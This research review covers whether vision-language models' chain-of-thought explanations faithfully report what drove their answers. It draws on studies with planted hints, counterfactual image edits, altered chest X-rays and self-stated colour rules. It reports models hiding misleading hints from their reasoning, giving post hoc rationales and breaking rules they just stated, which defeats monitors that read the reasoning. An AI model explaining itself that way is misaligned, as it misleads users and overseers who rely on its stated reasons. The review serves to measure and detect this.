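When a model settles on its answer partly determines whether its chain of thought could reveal the real cause of that answer. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, studied this in 18 open VLMs on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and science. They cut off each chain of thought after every step and measured the probability the model then gave each option.

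The models often favored their final answer before writing anything or within the first few steps. When that answer was wrong, later steps usually kept its probability high or raised it instead of correcting the error.

The researchers also calculated a "net gain" from reasoning, which is the share of initially wrong answers that reasoning corrects minus the share of initially right answers that it spoils. If a model starts with 40 wrong answers and 60 right ones, and reasoning corrects 10 and spoils 6, its net gain is 10/40 − 6/60, or 0.15. Models trained to reason generally had larger gains. On the mathematics problems, their accuracy also improved steadily as they wrote more, while the accuracy of ordinary models hardly changed. On the science questions, most models were already accurate after very little reasoning, and further steps added little.

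When a model's answer stays the same from early on, the written reasoning has less influence on it. This does not prove that the rationale is post hoc, because the model may simply be right at once and then explain why. "What is the man holding?" needs little calculation, so it is probably more like the science questions than the mathematics problems. If the sea in the image has already made "surfboard" the likely answer, the written reasoning may not change it.

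Sánchez Villegas and colleagues then planted misleading hints in the text, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated answer B. They used problems contained entirely in the image, so the hint was the only text that could point to an answer. Another model read the chains of thought. In one task, it was told that there might be a hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the reasoning. In the other, it was not told about hints and judged whether the answer came mainly from the text or from the image.

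Explanations from models trained to reason were easier to judge when the judge knew about the hint, because these models tended to mention it. When the judge didn't know, their long, fluent reasoning often seemed to be based on the image. The result was reversed for ordinary models, which seldom mentioned the hint but gave short explanations that visibly conflicted with the picture. A stronger judge, GPT-5.4-mini, did about as well as the original in a smaller check, so a weak judge probably doesn't fully explain the difficulty.

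This is a problem for anyone reading explanations to detect the influence of scene context. A user does not know in advance which part of the background might mislead a model, much like the judge that had no information about hints.

### Leaving out the cue without being unfaithful

Balasubramanian and colleagues, like Turpin and colleagues before them, count reasoning as unfaithful if it leaves out a cue that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such an omission may only mean the reasoning is incomplete. A model's computation is spread over a huge number of internal steps, so any short written account has to leave things out. Zaman and Srivastava tested text models with three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, a label in the prompt's metadata, and black squares that marked the suggested option. In the three smaller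 models, the reasoning never mentioned the hint for at least 80% of the answers that switched to the hinted option.

They then applied other tests to the reasoning that did not mention the cue. One test replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. Another test made the model unlearn individual steps of its reasoning. For some models, more than 50% of the reasoning counted as faithful by this measure.

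One experiment separates two ways a hint can affect an answer. The direct effect is the rise in the hinted answer's probability when the researchers add the hint but keep the reasoning the model wrote for the original question. The indirect effect is the rise when they leave the hint out but insert the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it. Suppose the hinted answer's probability starts at 0.1. If it rises to 0.4 with the hint and the original reasoning, the direct effect is 0.3. If it rises to 0.5 with the new reasoning and no hint, the indirect effect is 0.4.

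With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three smaller models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer. However, reasoning often states an answer before the model gives its final one, and the model may simply copy it. Rahimiakbar and colleagues found something similar with images. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B misleading cues on 50 recolored photographs and supplied the start of its response. The model got 30 right when given the reasoning from the uncued version, 38 when given only the answer from that version, and one when given the reasoning with the answer edited out. An indirect effect can therefore come mostly from the stated answer, with little contribution from the reasons around it.

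Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. If c of the n responses that followed the hint mention it, the chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. For one model with the professor's hint, this reached nearly 90% with 16 responses. They take the rise as evidence that the hint shaped the reasoning all along and that a single response often had no room to mention it.

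The rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because this measure cannot fall as k grows. If 10 of 100 responses mention the hint, the chance of seeing at least one mention is 10% with one response and 84% with 16, whatever the reason for the omissions. The judge's errors add up in the same way. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava point out that the measure barely rose for the other two hints in the smaller models, which they would not expect if mentions occurred at random. But it would also stay low if the models almost never mentioned those hints. A user also normally reads only one response.

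They are right that omission and falsehood are different faults, and that leaving out a cue does not prove that the stated reasons had no effect. Barez and colleagues partly agree. They expect reasoning to report only the factors that were critical to the answer, not every internal computation, but they warn that any notable degree of unfaithfulness remains dangerous.

Zaman and Srivastava's distinction applies to Model C from the seaside example, where "he is holding a board" is only part of the reason for the answer. For Model B, the same sentence gives a reason that did not affect the answer. Both explanations leave out the waves, so a test that only checks whether the waves are mentioned would give them the same result.

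## From 2023: changing the picture and checking the explanation

Researchers can also treat a rationale as a prediction about how the model will behave. If a model answers "surfboard" because the man is holding a board, its answer should change when he is holding something else. Studies with planted cues change the input and then check whether the reasoning mentions the change. Researchers can also start from the explanation, change what it cites, and see whether the model behaves as the explanation implies.

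### Two tests for text models

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) proposed one test of each kind for text models. Suppose a model reads "A man in a wetsuit walks along the beach with a board under his arm", answers that he is carrying a surfboard, and explains, "He has a board under his arm."

The first test inserts words until the answer changes. If adding "snowy" before "beach" changes the model's answer to "snowboard", but its new explanation still mentions only the board, the explanation has left out something that changed the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank later extended this test to VLMs.

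The second test builds a new input from the stated reasons alone, such as "A man has a board under his arm." If the model now answers "plank", the reasons it gave were not enough to produce its original answer, so the wetsuit or the beach must have contributed too.

Neither test removes the stated reason and checks whether the answer depended on it. Doing this with a picture requires a counterfactual image, a copy with only one thing changed. Image-editing tools only recently became good enough to make such copies automatically.

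### Editing what the explanation cites

Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing (EDCT) uses these editors. Ding and colleagues published a first version in 2025, with 120 questions. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, enlarged it to 300 questions and changed the scoring. The newer version works as follows:

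1. A VLM answers a question about a picture, then explains its answer in the same conversation.
2. A separate language model lists the visual features that the explanation gives as reasons, such as an oval ball, and keeps at most the two most important.
3. The language model writes an instruction for changing each feature, and an image editor carries it out. The second edit starts from the picture that the first one produced.
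4. A program checks that each edit is local. It outlines the target and compares the old and new pictures. More than 10% of the pixels inside the outline must have changed, and less than 30% of those outside it. The editor gets one more try if an edit fails, and the researchers discard edits that fail twice.
5. The VLM answers the same question about the edited picture and explains its new answer.
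6. A language model acting as judge gives two scores of 0 or 1. Answer consistency is 1 if the new answer fits the edited picture. Explanation faithfulness is 1 if the new explanation relies only on things that are still true of it.

The result for each edit is the product of the two scores, so the model has to pass on both:

counterfactual consistency = answer consistency × explanation faithfulness

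In one example, a model asked what sport a picture shows answers "rugby" and gives the oval ball as its reason. The editor replaces the ball with a round soccer ball, but the model still answers "rugby" and describes an oval ball, so it scores 0. In another, a model dates a street scene to the 1950s, citing its cars. When the editor replaces them with cars from the 1990s, the model changes its answer to the 1990s and cites a newer car, so it scores 1.

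The local-edit check is fairly loose. An edit that turns a surfboard into a paddle could alter more than a quarter of the beach and still pass. Ding and colleagues compared the check with two people's judgments of whether 128 edits were valid, and it agreed with them in 90% and 95% of cases. This is reassuring about whether the editor made the requested change, but less so about small background changes, which people may not notice or mind.

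### The surfboard becomes a paddle

Models A and B both answer "surfboard" and explain, "He is holding a board." A bases its answer on the board and B on the sea. The first two rows of the table show what should happen when the editor turns the board into a paddle. In the third row, B instead gives the faithful explanation, which cites the sea, so the editor changes the waves.

| | Edit | New answer and explanation | Answer × explanation |
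|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: "He is holding a board" | Board becomes paddle | "Paddle. He is holding a paddle." | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Model B: "He is holding a board" | Board becomes paddle | "Surfboard. He is holding a board." | 0 × 0 = 0 |
| Model B: "There are waves behind him" | Waves become a lawn | "Phone. He is standing on a lawn." | 0 × 1 = 0 |

The first two rows are a real advance, because a single edit separates two models that readers' ratings could not tell apart.

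The third row shows a problem with EDCT. According to its explanation, Model B relied on the waves, and its answer changed when the waves were removed, as the explanation implied. But the man is still holding a surfboard, so "phone" is wrong, and EDCT gives credit for a changed answer only if the edit justifies the change. B therefore scores 0 whether or not its explanation is faithful. EDCT measures whether a model responds sensibly to an edited picture. That overlaps with faithfulness for models that reason well, but a model that reasons badly gets no credit for explaining its reasoning accurately.

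### When an unchanged answer is valid

Under the 2025 version of EDCT, if an explanation cites a feature as decisive, changing that feature must change the output in a predictable way. This rule is too strict when a picture contains more than one good reason for the answer. Ding and colleagues give the example of a model that recognizes a car by its headlights, tires and windshield. If the editor removes the headlights, the object is still obviously a car, and the model would be wrong to change its answer.

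The 2026 version therefore allows what Ding and colleagues call valid invariance, in which an unchanged answer can score 1 if the remaining evidence still supports it. The new explanation must then rely on that evidence, such as the tires and windshield, and not mention headlights that are no longer there.

This is a reasonable correction, but it also lets some unfaithful explanations pass. Suppose Model B answers "surfboard" and generates the explanation that the man is holding a long board with a fin. The editor removes the fin. B still answers "surfboard" because the sea is still there, and its explanation generator, which takes the edited picture as input, now outputs "he is holding a long board". B scores 1 because the answer is right and the explanation is true, even though the answer depended on neither the fin nor the board.

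Removing every cited feature would close this gap, since an answer that depended on the fin and the board should change when both are gone. EDCT partly does this because its two edits accumulate. If the second edit replaced the board itself, B would fail.

Valid invariance also makes the judge's task harder. The judge has to decide whether enough evidence remains in the picture, but its instructions supply only the text of the question, both answers, both explanations and the editing instructions, so it has to infer the rest of the scene. This seems to work better than one might expect. Two people judged 100 of the edits and agreed on 88, and the automatic score matched their verdict on 83 of those 88.

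### How six models scored

Of the 300 questions, 160 are about everyday scenes and also require general knowledge, 80 are about driving, and 60 are about the positions and orientations of objects. Ding and colleagues selected them by hand, partly because they were sensitive to this kind of edit, so the scores do not estimate how often models fail on ordinary questions. The two middle columns show results after the first edit.

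| | Overall score | Answer consistent | Explanation consistent | Everyday | Driving | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
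| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

None of these models is among the best of late 2026. Even the highest scorer failed on four edits in ten.

Every model did better on answers than on explanations. For Gemma3-27B, the gap was 16 points, so in at least 16% of cases the new answer fitted the edited picture but the new explanation did not. Checking only the answers would have missed these cases.

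Small differences in the table are unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.58 over five runs of the whole test, with a standard deviation of 0.04, so its lead over GLM-4.6V could easily be chance. Its lead over Gemma3-27B is less likely to be chance.

The scores also depend on which language model runs the test. With the same image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.61 when Qwen3-235B extracted the features and judged the results, and 0.53 when GPT-5.2 did. That drop is half the gap between the best and worst models in the table. Because each language model did both jobs, the drop may come from stricter judging, a different choice of features to edit, or both. Switching the image editor changed the score by only about 0.01.

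The 2025 version had the same weakness. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.67 when Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from the same company, did the extraction and judging, but 0.56 when Qwen3-235B did. Scores from different setups are therefore not comparable, so the fall from 0.67 in 2025 to 0.60 in 2026 is not evidence that the model got worse.

### Removing objects and altering X-rays

In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026) test explanations by removing visual evidence and then comparing the models' explanations and predictions, according to a summary by Rahimiakbar and colleagues.

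Süss's thesis, *Faithfulness of Natural Language Explanations for Vision Language Models* (2026), extends the text tests to objects in pictures. A program erases an object to produce a matched pair of images, and two measures compare the models' behavior with their explanations. One is a visual form of the counterfactual test, and the other is correlational. In text research, a correlational test checks whether explanations mention a change more often when it shifts the answer's probabilities more, so it can use changes too weak to flip the answer.

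Süss tested seven VLMs on SNLI-VE, which, like e-SNLI-VE, asks models to judge a sentence against a picture. The explanations generally scored high on these measures of faithfulness, although unfaithful cases kept appearing. This result is more favorable than EDCT's, but the two don't really contradict each other, because the tests differ in task, models and scoring, and EDCT also penalizes a model for describing the edited picture wrongly.

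The thesis also found that models' explanations were more faithful when they came after the answer than before it. This is surprising if one expects reasoning given before the answer to be closer to its cause. Parcalabescu and Frank's results show the same tendency for three of their four models. An explanation given after the answer can be accurate if the model still has access to whatever determined that answer.

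In medicine, the consequences of a misleading explanation are more serious. Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, altered the text or the image in questions about chest X-rays and examined how six VLMs' reasoning responded. They scored three things, and Moll and colleagues name the failure that each one is meant to catch:

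- **Clinical fidelity:** the model invents or omits findings to justify its answer.
- **Causal attribution:** the model misidentifies the factors that determined its answer.
- **Confidence:** the model sounds more or less certain than it should.

A study compared the automatic scores with the judgments of four radiologists. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two judges put all cases in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, was 0.67 for attribution, 0.39 for fidelity and 0.09 for confidence. All three were within the range of agreement among the radiologists themselves. The low figure for confidence is therefore probably due to how hard tone is to judge, but it still makes that score nearly useless.

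The attribution results are the most relevant to faithfulness, and the scoring is most reliable there. Proprietary models scored 25.0% and open ones 1.4%, although some open models matched them in answer accuracy. Fidelity scores were much closer, at 36.1% and 31.7%. An open model could thus describe an X-ray about as truthfully as a proprietary one, yet almost never identify what had influenced its answer. Moll and colleagues also found that a model could acknowledge an inserted cue without basing its reasoning on the image, and that text cues changed explanations more than visual ones did.

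### When the model does not see the change

A model can fail these tests because it did not notice the edit. In the rugby example, the model may have perceived the round ball as oval, perhaps because everything around it suggested rugby. Its explanation would then accurately report a mistaken perception. Or it may have recognized the field and players, answered "rugby", and added the ball because people usually mention it. EDCT gives the model 0 in both cases. Ding and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity in a similar example, where a model kept describing a racket's strings after the editor had replaced them with a solid surface. They attribute the error either to misreading the image or to relying on prior expectations.

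Some of their results suggest that misperception is common. All six models scored lowest on the spatial questions, where the edits may change something as subtle as the direction an object faces. In a small additional study, Qwen3-VL-8B counted vehicle axles with 69.0% accuracy in the original pictures and 34.5% in edited ones. A model that miscounts axles will usually explain its answer with the wrong number, whether or not the explanation is faithful.

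One way to separate the two possibilities is to ask about the edited feature directly, in a new conversation. If the model's answer is "round" when the only question is about the ball's shape, but its explanation of the original answer describes the ball as oval, the model can identify the shape and the explanation is suspect. If both responses describe the ball as oval, the failure shows little about faithfulness.

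### Rules that models state and then break

Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) included a check of this kind in *When to Call an Apple Red*. They also made the prediction explicit by having models state a rule in advance for what share of an object's pixels must be a certain color before the object counts as that color.

The pictures are black-and-white line drawings, each showing an object that a program colored in small squares, covering anywhere from none to all of it. Some objects are in their usual color, such as a red apple, some are in an unusual color, such as a blue strawberry, and the rest are plain shapes with no usual color. The question is always what color the object is in the image. If a model's threshold is 50% and an apple is 20% red, the model should answer "white". A response is faithful if it follows the model's own rule, and no threshold is right or wrong in itself.

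GPT-5-mini broke its rule in nearly 60% of cases involving objects with a strong usual color. In one response, it set the threshold at 50%, noted that most of the apple's pixels were white, and then answered "red", contradicting the reasoning it had just given.

The object's usual color seems to be responsible. Nemitz and colleagues compared objects in their usual color with plain shapes that had similar amounts of visible color. All five models followed their rules less often for the objects, by 5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 25 to 32 points for the other four. When the drawings contained no color, every model except Claude Opus 4.6 still named a color in 15% to 25% of cases.

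Nemitz and colleagues asked the models to estimate the amount of color to test whether they had misjudged it. GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the true figures, so poor estimation cannot explain why GPT-5-mini broke its rules. The other three models overestimated, which may explain some of their violations.

The rules were not very stable, since each model's stated threshold was higher when the drawing had more color. For Qwen3.5-9B, it rose from 30% for an uncolored object to more than 60% for a fully colored one. The model seems to have made up its rule to fit the picture, much as a post hoc rationale is made to fit an answer.

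Nemitz and colleagues report that people, by contrast, keep to their rules. The 173 participants stated an average threshold of 60% if asked before seeing the drawings and 52% if asked afterward, but they switched to the color name at about 33% and 26%. For drawings that were about half colored, only about 30% of responses followed the stated rule. The researchers attribute this to people's known tendency to overestimate how much of a scene a color covers. More than 80% of responses were consistent with the thresholds that people actually applied.

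This defense of the participants is only partly convincing. The research on overestimation that Nemitz and colleagues cite found errors of 10% to 20%. Even an error of 20 points would make 33% coverage look like 53%, still below the stated 60%. Scoring people against a threshold inferred from their own responses is also lenient, because anyone who responds consistently scores well, whatever rule they stated. The stronger evidence is that people treated apples, blue strawberries and pentagons almost alike, so knowledge of what color things usually are was not what made them depart from their rules.

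An apple's usual color, much like a surfboard's usual surroundings, is a regularity that makes an answer likely before the model examines the evidence. In this experiment, the regularity overrode a rule the model had just written down.

### Predicting an answer in advance

A model can also predict its own answer to a question before it receives all the information. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* tested ten VLMs this way. Each model received one of two inputs, such as a film's plot summary without its poster, and named the film's genres. It then predicted what it would answer if it also had the poster. The researchers then supplied the poster and compared the prediction with the model's real answer. A prediction counts as faithful if it matches what the model does, even when the model is wrong. By this standard, Model B's statement about the waves would count as faithful.

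On every task, the typical model predicted in fewer than 10% of cases that restoring the missing input would change its answer. But when the input was restored, the typical model changed its answer for 70% of the films and 29% of the questions about driving scenes, where half of the camera views had been missing.

The method causes part of this gap. Suppose a model assigns a 30% chance to naming the same genres after seeing the poster, and at most a 5% chance to any other particular combination. Its best single guess is its current answer, so it will never predict a change, even though it assigns a 70% chance to one. The researchers also told models that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. When they removed that remark for two models, the typical rate of predicted changes for films rose from 10% to 32%.

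The models also had to report whether the information they had was sufficient, a question that avoids the first of these problems. They seldom reported that it was insufficient, though they were often right when they did, and many answers changed after a model had reported that its information was sufficient. This is a poor sign for rationales about pictures, because if a model's report does not reflect how much a missing poster would affect its answer, its rationale may also fail to reflect the effect of a visible beach.

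### Changing the background and keeping the object

EDCT edits only what an explanation cites. If the explanation is "he is holding a board", the sea stays in every version of the picture, so the test cannot show how much the sea contributed. Ding and colleagues say that passing means only that the edits revealed no inconsistency, and does not prove that an explanation reflects the model's internal process.

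The complementary edit keeps the man and the board but replaces the beach with, say, a car park. Agarwal and colleagues similarly erased irrelevant objects, but their models gave no explanations. The table shows how four models might respond to both edits. All four originally answered "surfboard" and explained, "He is holding a board." Model C is the one that needs both a long, flat object and the waves. Model D is new and answers "surfboard" if it detects either a board or the sea.

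| | Board becomes a bucket, beach stays | Beach becomes a car park, board stays |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (the board) | "Bucket" | "Surfboard" |
| Model B (the sea) | "Surfboard" | "Phone" |
| Model C (long object and waves) | "Bucket" | "Ironing board" |
| Model D (board or sea) | "Surfboard" | "Surfboard" |

EDCT makes only the first edit, which both A and C pass. The second edit shows that C also needed the waves, which its explanation did not mention. The second edit alone would not be enough, because D passes it too. Only A responds to both edits as its explanation implies.

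The choice of replacement also affects the result. Like a surfboard, a paddle is long and fairly flat, so if the editor had used a paddle instead of a bucket, C might have kept answering "surfboard" and failed the first edit. Testing only one replacement can therefore make a partly accurate explanation look entirely accurate or entirely wrong.

To score the background edit, researchers would have to consider the original explanation. If the explanation mentions only the board and the answer changes, it left out something that mattered. If it mentions the waves, a changed answer is expected and should count in its favor. Unlike EDCT, this rule would give Model B credit for its faithful explanation.

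Replacing the background is an unfair test of the answer when the setting is legitimate evidence, for example when the man's body hides most of the board. This is less of a problem when testing the explanation. The model could reasonably use the sea, but its explanation should then include it.

Researchers could verify the edit with EDCT's program by reversing the limits, so that the man and the board stay almost the same and the rest changes. They would also need a control for damage from the editing, such as replacing the beach with a different beach. If answers change as often with a new beach as with a car park, the cause is probably the editing and not the loss of the sea.

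Researchers would learn more by recording probabilities as well as answers. Suppose the probability of "surfboard" is 0.9 in the original picture, 0.2 when a bucket replaces the board, and 0.4 when a car park replaces the beach. The explanation "he is holding a board" then includes the larger influence but omits the beach, even though replacing it lowered the probability by 50 percentage points.

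If the model calls the board an ironing board in the car park, even both edits together would not show why. The new background may have changed how the model perceived the object, or the model may have perceived the same long, flat shape and guessed differently. In the first case, the model did use the board in the original picture, but the sea affected how it perceived the board. Asking the model about the object's shape and size in each setting would help to distinguish the two cases.
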